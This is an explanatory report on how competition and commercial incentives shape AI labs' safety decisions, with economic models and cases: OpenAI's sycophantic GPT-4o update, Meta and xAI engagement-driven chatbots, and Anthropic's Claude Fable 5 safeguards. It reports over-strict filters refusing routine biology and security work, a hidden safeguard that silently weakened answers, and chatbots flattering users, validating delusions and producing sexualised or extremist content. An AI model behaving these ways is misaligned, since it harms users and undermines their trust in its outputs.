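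When companies already have the highest performance they can practically reach, they can't trade extra safety for more performance, so a safety breakthrough always lowers the risk. Companies that care little about safety are the ones that have already reached this limit, so, oddly, they are where safety research helps most reliably. More careful companies still have room to raise performance, so they may need a large breakthrough before total risk falls. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself raises the limit on performance.

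Correcting an exaggerated estimate of how much a safeguard reduces performance could have the same effect as a small breakthrough. If a lab learns that a classifier reduces performance by 0.2% instead of 2%, it will probably ship the classifier, but it may also rely on that protection to release a more dangerous model.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem called the "dangerous valley", where a model is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else. If a model is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it. If it is very safe, the developer releases it and society benefits.

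Suppose that releasing a model is worth $2 billion to the lab and $4 billion to society as a whole, and that an accident would again cost the lab $20 billion and society $200 billion. The lab gains from a release if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. If the chance is 15%, the lab doesn't release the model, so there is no accident. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 5% makes release profitable for the lab, but society's expected loss from an accident is then $10 billion, which exceeds the $4 billion benefit.

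So the earlier conclusion that the lab should always ship the safeguard holds only if it would have released the model anyway. Anthropic's safeguards for its Mythos-class model, for example, affected whether it released the model publicly at all. Whether such a release falls in the valley depends on the remaining risk, which nobody can measure well. Guest and colleagues point out that a developer may therefore enter the valley by mistake. They suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and limits on how many companies can make such a release on their own.

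### Customers who pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a more favorable account of competition. The model has one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its system. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such accidents by collecting data for extra safety training or by paying the provider to do more safety training.

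An agency's cost per unit of output is:

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the cost of imperfect training, k is the agency's own safety data, and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful for a particular business, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and those customers add to its own profit but not to the industry's. With five agencies selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the paper's formulas imply that each gains 2.3 times as much from lowering its costs as it would if all five were maximising their joint profit. If accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, each agency aims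 for about 53% more data than would maximise joint profit.

The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. In the main model, it bears no direct cost from accidents and earns from safety only through the fees it negotiates. Since it gets only part of the benefit, it may invest too little. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

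When the provider invests more in safety, the firms do less safety work of their own, sometimes none, though total safety doesn't fall. Many of the downstream developers in Gao and colleagues' survey similarly relied on their suppliers for safety.

In Tsoy's model, adding competitors can also reduce total safety investment, because stronger competition lowers each firm's profits and therefore the value of cutting its costs. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so the result doesn't cover labs worried that safeguards will hurt performance.

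### What a delay can buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats delay as time in which a lab can learn to make its models safer, whereas the selfish lab's rule counts it only as a loss. The paper covers a future period of very fast progress, when AI does much of the AI research. A lab divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research, and what it learns about safety lowers the risk of every later model.

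Gan asks when a regulator can keep two promises: that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling, and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late. The limit on delays is meant to stop a rival from taking the lead.

In the main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without any safety research, so the lab has to halve it 5.8 times. Even if the lab uses all its computing for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the risk ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay.

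One plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The lab spends a year entirely on safety and then repeats its original development schedule. By then it has four times as much computing, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose all of the value of the lab's services in the first two years, which is 13% of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the lab can start with only 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

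These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Gan also represents the rival as a fixed time limit, so it never reacts to what the lab does. But the paper identifies a belief that the selfish lab's rule leaves out, which is how productive safety research is. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on this, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so two labs could agree exactly on what they would lose by waiting a month and still disagree about whether to wait.

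### Why the models disagree about competition

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong's team mainly because they consider accidents that harm different people. When a travel agency's chatbot misleads a customer, the agency loses business to its rivals, so competition discourages carelessness. In the race that Armstrong's team describes, the careless team gets ahead, and a disaster hurts its rivals as much as itself.

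Both can be right about AI labs, but for different safeguards. Competition should encourage a lab to prevent wrong answers and deleted files, which drive customers away. It should discourage safeguards that protect only people who don't use the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The IBM developers ranked risks largely by their effect on the business, which fits the first prediction.

The value of winning commercial leadership also matters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan separates two reasons for labs to hurry. Each lab wants to win that leadership, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing labs finish the period of fast progress in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Removing the contest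 for leadership closes more than 90% of this gap in risk if Gan removes it before the other cause, and 65% on average across both orders.

Gan did not measure how much labs care about winning, though. Gan assumes that racing labs use half their computing for capability research, then sets the prize at whatever strength would make this rational. The prize therefore accounts for all the haste that the other causes can't explain. Gan's figures also imply that labs facing a risk below about 12% would race at least this hard without a prize. Labs that merely believed the risk was that low would do the same, and an observer could easily mistake their optimism for competitive pressure.

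Models also differ on whether rivals can respond to restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that if one player waits, the other will go ahead. Disaster is then just as likely either way and hurts both players equally, so only the prize affects a player's choice. Even a worse potential disaster wouldn't slow anyone down in this model. Tan's remedies are to make the lab that deploys first liable for the harm or to make it share the prize.

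*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see when the other stops development. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. Once the monthly risk of disaster exceeds 3%, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop by that point. But both may continue until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop.

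At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

Information mostly helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model and hurts in Armstrong's because the firms learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn that a rival has stopped and can stop in return. This would give AI labs a reason to announce pauses and safeguards but be more careful about revealing how far ahead they are. Even news of a pause can backfire when trust is middling, because a firm that expects to hear quickly if its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

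Competition can also delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may rush to get the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue that dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also argue that above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

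### Evidence from factories under pressure

None of these models shows how much competition affects safety in practice. The best comparison may be US manufacturing, where Chinese imports grew quickly for reasons individual factories couldn't control. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) uses factory injury records from 1996 to 2007.

Over five years, Chinese imports in an average industry grew by about 128%. This added about 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 points at the median plant. There was no significant increase at the largest plants. On average, import competition led to about half an extra injury or illness a year for every 100 workers, and about one at the smallest plants.

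A common cause, such as falling demand, might have both raised injuries at factories and made them lose ground to imports, so McManus and Schaur used two separate measures of competition. One aimed to isolate import growth caused by China's rising supply, and the other used a 2001 change in US tariff policy. The tariff change raised injury growth at the smallest plants by about 6 points over five years. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the estimated effect was an increase with both measures. Workers who fear for their jobs may also hide injuries, in which case the true increase was larger.

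Their explanation is that most of a firm's losses from an injury come later, through higher insurance premiums, lost productivity and a damaged reputation, and a firm that closes first avoids them. A firm close to failure therefore has less reason to prevent injuries and more reason to push for output that might save it. Workers may also have chosen to work faster because they were afraid of losing their jobs, which would raise injuries without any decision by managers.

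If the selfish lab has a 50% chance of going out of business before it would have to pay for the accident, the safeguard is worth $100 million to it instead of $200 million. The lab then skips the safeguard even at its true cost of $110 million.

Injuries also rose in mines when metal prices were high, so a lab may cut back on safety in a boom as well as when it is falling behind and might not survive. The leading labs are closer in size to the plants that showed no significant increase in injuries, so the factory results apply more directly to small labs and to any large lab that fears it will fail.

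Bengio and colleagues warn that labs that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize speed, and that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments may face the same trade-off if they see AI as a contest with other countries. Still, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which a simple race model would not predict. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence, however, on how well these measures work in the long run.

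## Why have labs weakened or skipped safety training?

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them.

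OpenAI unknowingly weakened a restraint on flattery when it changed the model's training for other reasons. It then had to decide whether some testers' doubts justified stopping an update that users liked.

### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI puts each update through four kinds of check. Offline tests score the model on fixed sets of questions on topics such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff talk to the model at length to see whether it behaves sensibly, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests measure whether the model gives dangerous answers. A small number of users also try the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use ChatGPT.

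OpenAI describes only its safety tests as launch-blocking. Those tests mostly covered malicious users seeking help to do harm, though the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. Frontier models also went through checks for severe risks such as bioweapons.

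OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. But none of the pre-launch tests measured it, so a sycophantic model could pass every test that could block its launch.

### How users' ratings weakened the restraint on flattery

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

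Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, because its lead in users' ratings now outweighs the frank answer's lead on the primary signal.

The new signal may not be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, blamed part of the behaviour on the system message, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI has not said how much each cause contributed.

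### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good and users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' ratings, despite what it called the testers' "subjective flags", and a week later described this as the wrong call.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

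In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer interested users an early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

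Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept these promises, because the company had published no technical details of the fixes. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the update, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of candidates that OpenAI tested on users. HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then said that HH felt off.

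The two accounts agree on the order of events and on the decision, but they differ in three ways:

- **The warning.** OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.
- **The user metrics.** OpenAI says that users liked the model and lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures. Four employees said specifically that HH brought people back more often, and the newspaper reports that return visits had become an important measure by then.
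- **The version that OpenAI restored.** OpenAI called it more balanced. The newspaper reports that this March version, GG, was also too flattering, and Altman himself complained on X about "the last couple of" updates.

The first difference matters most for preventing a repeat. If the testers had only a vague unease, a good test for sycophancy might have given executives evidence they could act on. If the testers had already named the problem, the company also needed to give them the power to stop a launch. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion happened outside formal testing, but OpenAI's version makes the warning sound much weaker. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and many of the employees spoke anonymously.

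The choice of GG is the clearest trade-off in the story. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose it over an older, less flattering version because going back would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In Leike's terms, that loss would have been a performance tax.

### Measured benefits and unmeasured harm

An A/B test can show within days that users like a new model, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of the harm. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when people emailed Altman and other leaders about the incredible conversations they were having with ChatGPT.

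The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Because reporters gathered these cases, they can't show how common such crises were or how many the chatbot caused, and some of the crises began before the April update. But the cases took months to collect, while the figures favouring HH were ready before launch.

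Users quickly noticed the most absurd flattery. They asked ChatGPT about deliberately terrible business ideas, posted its praise online, and got HH withdrawn within days. GG's flattery was easier to miss, and GG remained the default until August.

Even a lab that looks for this kind of harm may not find it in an A/B test. Suppose 100,000 people take part, half of them using the new version. The lab will probably detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share who return the next day. But suppose the update also raises the share who show possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07%, OpenAI's later estimate for ChatGPT users, to 0.084%. The lab would then expect 35 such people in one group and 42 in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. It would need more than 300,000 people in each group for a 50% chance of detecting the increase. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time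 of the estimate, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people showing these signs.

Asking users what they think doesn't solve the problem, because they may prefer the version that harms them, and other people affected by its advice don't get to rate it. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person, perhaps partly because the model's answers mentioned that person less often.

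Heavy use may even be a warning sign. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that this is only a correlation, and people who are already lonely may chat more. But if heavy use causes some of the harm, a lab that measures success by return visits would sometimes count harmful use as success.

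OpenAI used people's ratings to train HH, then relied on similar ratings to judge the result. Ratings can influence a model far more in training than through A/B tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that each test gives the developer only one bit of information, whether to adopt the update, and expresses doubt that such methods had shaped models much when it was written. But if users' ratings favour flattery, an A/B test based on them will favour a model that has learned to flatter.

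OpenAI therefore undervalued what it would gain by holding back HH, which is a different mistake from overestimating an alignment tax. Waiting might indeed have meant fewer return visits, but the company misjudged the trade-off because it had a number for that loss and only the testers' unease to weigh against it.

### "Code Orange" and the loosening of October 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima, recounts that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time but restored it for paying customers after a backlash. People involved in GPT-4o's training said colleagues credited it with big jumps in daily users. A less flattering model may well have cost OpenAI some business,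 though GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. They say he told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a separate "code red" and delayed work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

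On 14 October Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had new tools and had mitigated the serious problems (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, 2025). He also promised erotica for verified adults in December (404 Media, *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*). In a follow-up post he said that teenagers and users in distress would keep stronger protections (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*).

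Altman's argument is about false positives. If a restriction protects a small group but annoys everyone, a lab with a tool that can identify that group can drop the restriction for everyone else. That is reasonable if the tool works, but in his announcement Altman gave no figures for how well it worked or how many people the restrictions had bothered. He also didn't mention competition. "Code Orange" came in the same month and concerned the same complaint, but the reporting doesn't establish that one led to the other.

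In March 2026, OpenAI put the erotica part of its plan on hold indefinitely after staff questioned whether it suited the company's mission and investors weighed the reputational risk against the possible revenue, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the erotica still had no launch date in September.

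OpenAI also retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then the harm was much easier to see, as a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. OpenAI also had much less business to lose, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

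### Developers that named usefulness or engagement

Nous Research, which makes open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, has been unusually frank about leaving out refusals. Teknium and Quesnelle (2024) write in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that their training data strongly encourages the model to follow instructions "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. They chose this approach partly for usefulness and partly on principle, declaring that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime".

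The next version, Hermes 4, refused much less often than four comparable open-weight models. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the largest Hermes 4 model, when reasoning, scored 57.1 on RefusalBench, where a higher score mostly means that a model answers requests that others tend to refuse. The other four scored between 15.4 and 34.3. Refusing less didn't reliably go with better results on other tests. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, Hermes 4 scored 81.9, far above Cogito's 40.8 but below DeepSeek R1's 86.5, and both of those models refused much more often. The models also differ in many ways besides refusals, so these scores can't show how refusal training would have affected Hermes.

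Google's case is less clear. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own safety tests, by 4.1% for text and 9.6% for prompts with images, according to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*. It attributed part of the decline to errors in the automated tests. But it also acknowledged a "tension" between following instructions on sensitive topics and obeying its safety policies, as All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns* reports. Google was explaining why a model that followed instructions more closely broke more safety rules, not saying that it had cut back on safety training.

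That tension doesn't seem to be permanent. In a later comparison, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports better text safety than Gemini 3 Flash, while unjustified refusals remain low.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named engagement after its chatbot Grok posted extremist messages on X in July 2025. Its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". These lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases in order to engage the user. xAI called the effect undesired and removed the lines, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. The fault was in the instructions rather than the training, so this is a case of a wish for engagement overriding safety training that xAI had already done.

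### Cases where outsiders infer the reason

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that DALL·E 2's less restricted rivals were more popular, but warns that this link is "only correlation". For instance, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers, which would have attracted users whatever its restrictions. The comparison also doesn't show why Stable Diffusion's developers chose fewer restrictions.

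A fair test would randomly assign users to a more restricted or less restricted version of the same model. OpenAI had this kind of comparison for HH but drew the wrong conclusion because the test measured what users liked.

The evidence about Meta comes from internal documents and anonymous accounts. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior to accept when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, but the company said these passages were errors and removed them. According to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed for more engaging chatbots because cautious ones seemed "boring".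 Meta didn't comment on his role.

LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* cites internal Meta documents from a court filing by the state of New Mexico. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach as a matter of choice and non-censorship. An employee also wrote in a message that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls but managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meta says the state picked its documents selectively and that they also show him wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents, and they give free choice as his reason, so it is an inference that engagement was his motive.

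Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned colleagues of an "inevitable societal backlash". The backlash came more than a year after the chatbots' release. Meta then stopped the chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers and admitted that its earlier guidelines had been inadequate, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports. In January 2026, it cut off teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version.

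The strongest evidence of a lab changing its training to attract users comes from former employees of xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), reports that xAI at first told its data labelers to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, xAI had changed that rule. Over the same period, Musk was promoting a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. For most of the year, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the evidence for its motive comes from employees' accounts.

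In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editing into X, and users began to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. On 6 January 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. The New York Times (2026) noted that he didn't mention the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Bier therefore announced the engagement record before the full estimate of the harm was available.

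Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. Some of that increase may have come from publicity about the scandal rather than demand for the images. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X announced that it would block such edits where they were illegal, and xAI began hiring more safety staff.

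## What happened when users complained about Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

OpenAI, Meta and xAI each had a weak or missing restraint, which they strengthened or added after the harm became public. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards it knew were too strict, and users complained almost at once. Over the next five months, the company changed those safeguards several times, usually in the direction users wanted but once in the opposite direction.

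### Strict filters in exchange for an early launch

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it). Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified when it happened. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

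A crude, strict filter is faster to build than a precise one. To tell a student's question about viruses from a weapon-maker's, a classifier needs detailed rules, many examples and a lot of testing, while one that blocks nearly all biology needs much less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the company avoided a delay tax by accepting a performance tax, in the form of weaker answers for biologists. It also took on a development tax, since it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the problem.

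Users began reporting the drawbacks within a day. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, a fault Anthropic had fixed by the time the article appeared. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

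Lee's complaint was fair by Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic later published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, and it included incident response and log analysis among the harmless uses. Lee's account doesn't show how common such errors were.

The strictness did seem to provide some protection. In an Anthropic test reported by SC Media, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task with the model's help. It succeeded 5.4% of the time with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, so neither figure is an estimate of the danger from real attacks.

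### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with developing frontier language models, Fable would give a worse answer without notifying them. In the original wording, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

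Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms do little to stop customers who are willing to break them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement explaining why it kept the safeguard secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice helps them work out where the line is. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time and probably a wider margin for error. An invisible one doesn't give that feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, ship it sooner and expect very few false positives, which made its alignment tax look low by the usual measures.

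Many AI researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Goldman notes that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

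The effect was again small on average but larger for a few customers. If the affected organisations had sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have weakened about 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They were probably heavy users, which would make the true share smaller.

Users were angry mainly because the safeguard was hidden, not because of how many answers it weakened. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Researchers who test models had a worse problem, because they might publish a score for a model that had been deliberately weakened. The safeguard could therefore reduce trust even among people whose requests it never affected. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% may have been accurate and still have left out most of the harm to the company.

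Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic gave in to the complaints and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. In response to the protest, Anthropic changed how the safeguard worked but kept it in place for the same purpose. This change came much faster than the response to complaints about the biology classifier, which affected far more people but took two months to change in a major way. That may be partly because Anthropic already had a visible fallback it could use, whereas a better biology classifier took weeks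 of work. It probably also helped that the critics were prominent and accused the company of dishonesty.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

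The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It rated the problem as minor but still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

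Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flagged, so customers couldn't know whether to expect slightly more interruptions or twice as many.

This was the only change that made the safeguards clearly stricter, and a government pushed for it. Anthropic says most of the benefit was political, because people could already get the same help from other models. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, though it reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

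The suspension also gave the lab more to lose from letting a harmful request through. An unnecessary block annoys one customer, who may or may not leave, but a harmful request that gets through and comes to the government's attention can take the whole product off the market for weeks. In the mining model, the government had raised κ, the part of the harm that falls on the firm. After June, even a lab that cared only about money would have had a reason to keep a wide safety margin.

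### Fewer biology fallbacks, but not for biologists

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at launch because medical work and weapons work are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against. The company feared that a well-resourced group could disguise weapons work as ordinary research.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier, which learns from a written set of rules that the company calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, help with biology coursework and support doctors with more clinical tasks.

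Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Professional protein designers may have seen no drop in fallbacks, but they did get a better substitute, because flagged biology requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. The August change cut f in the earlier formula for the average loss, f × (a − b), for the general public, while for professionals it probably only narrowed the gap between a and b.

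The 85% figure became less clear as it was repeated. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) then reported 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions". A pharmaceutical company that read only the Axios report would have wrongly expected fewer interventions in its own work. Reports can also understate a safeguard's drawbacks, at least when the developer is announcing an improvement.

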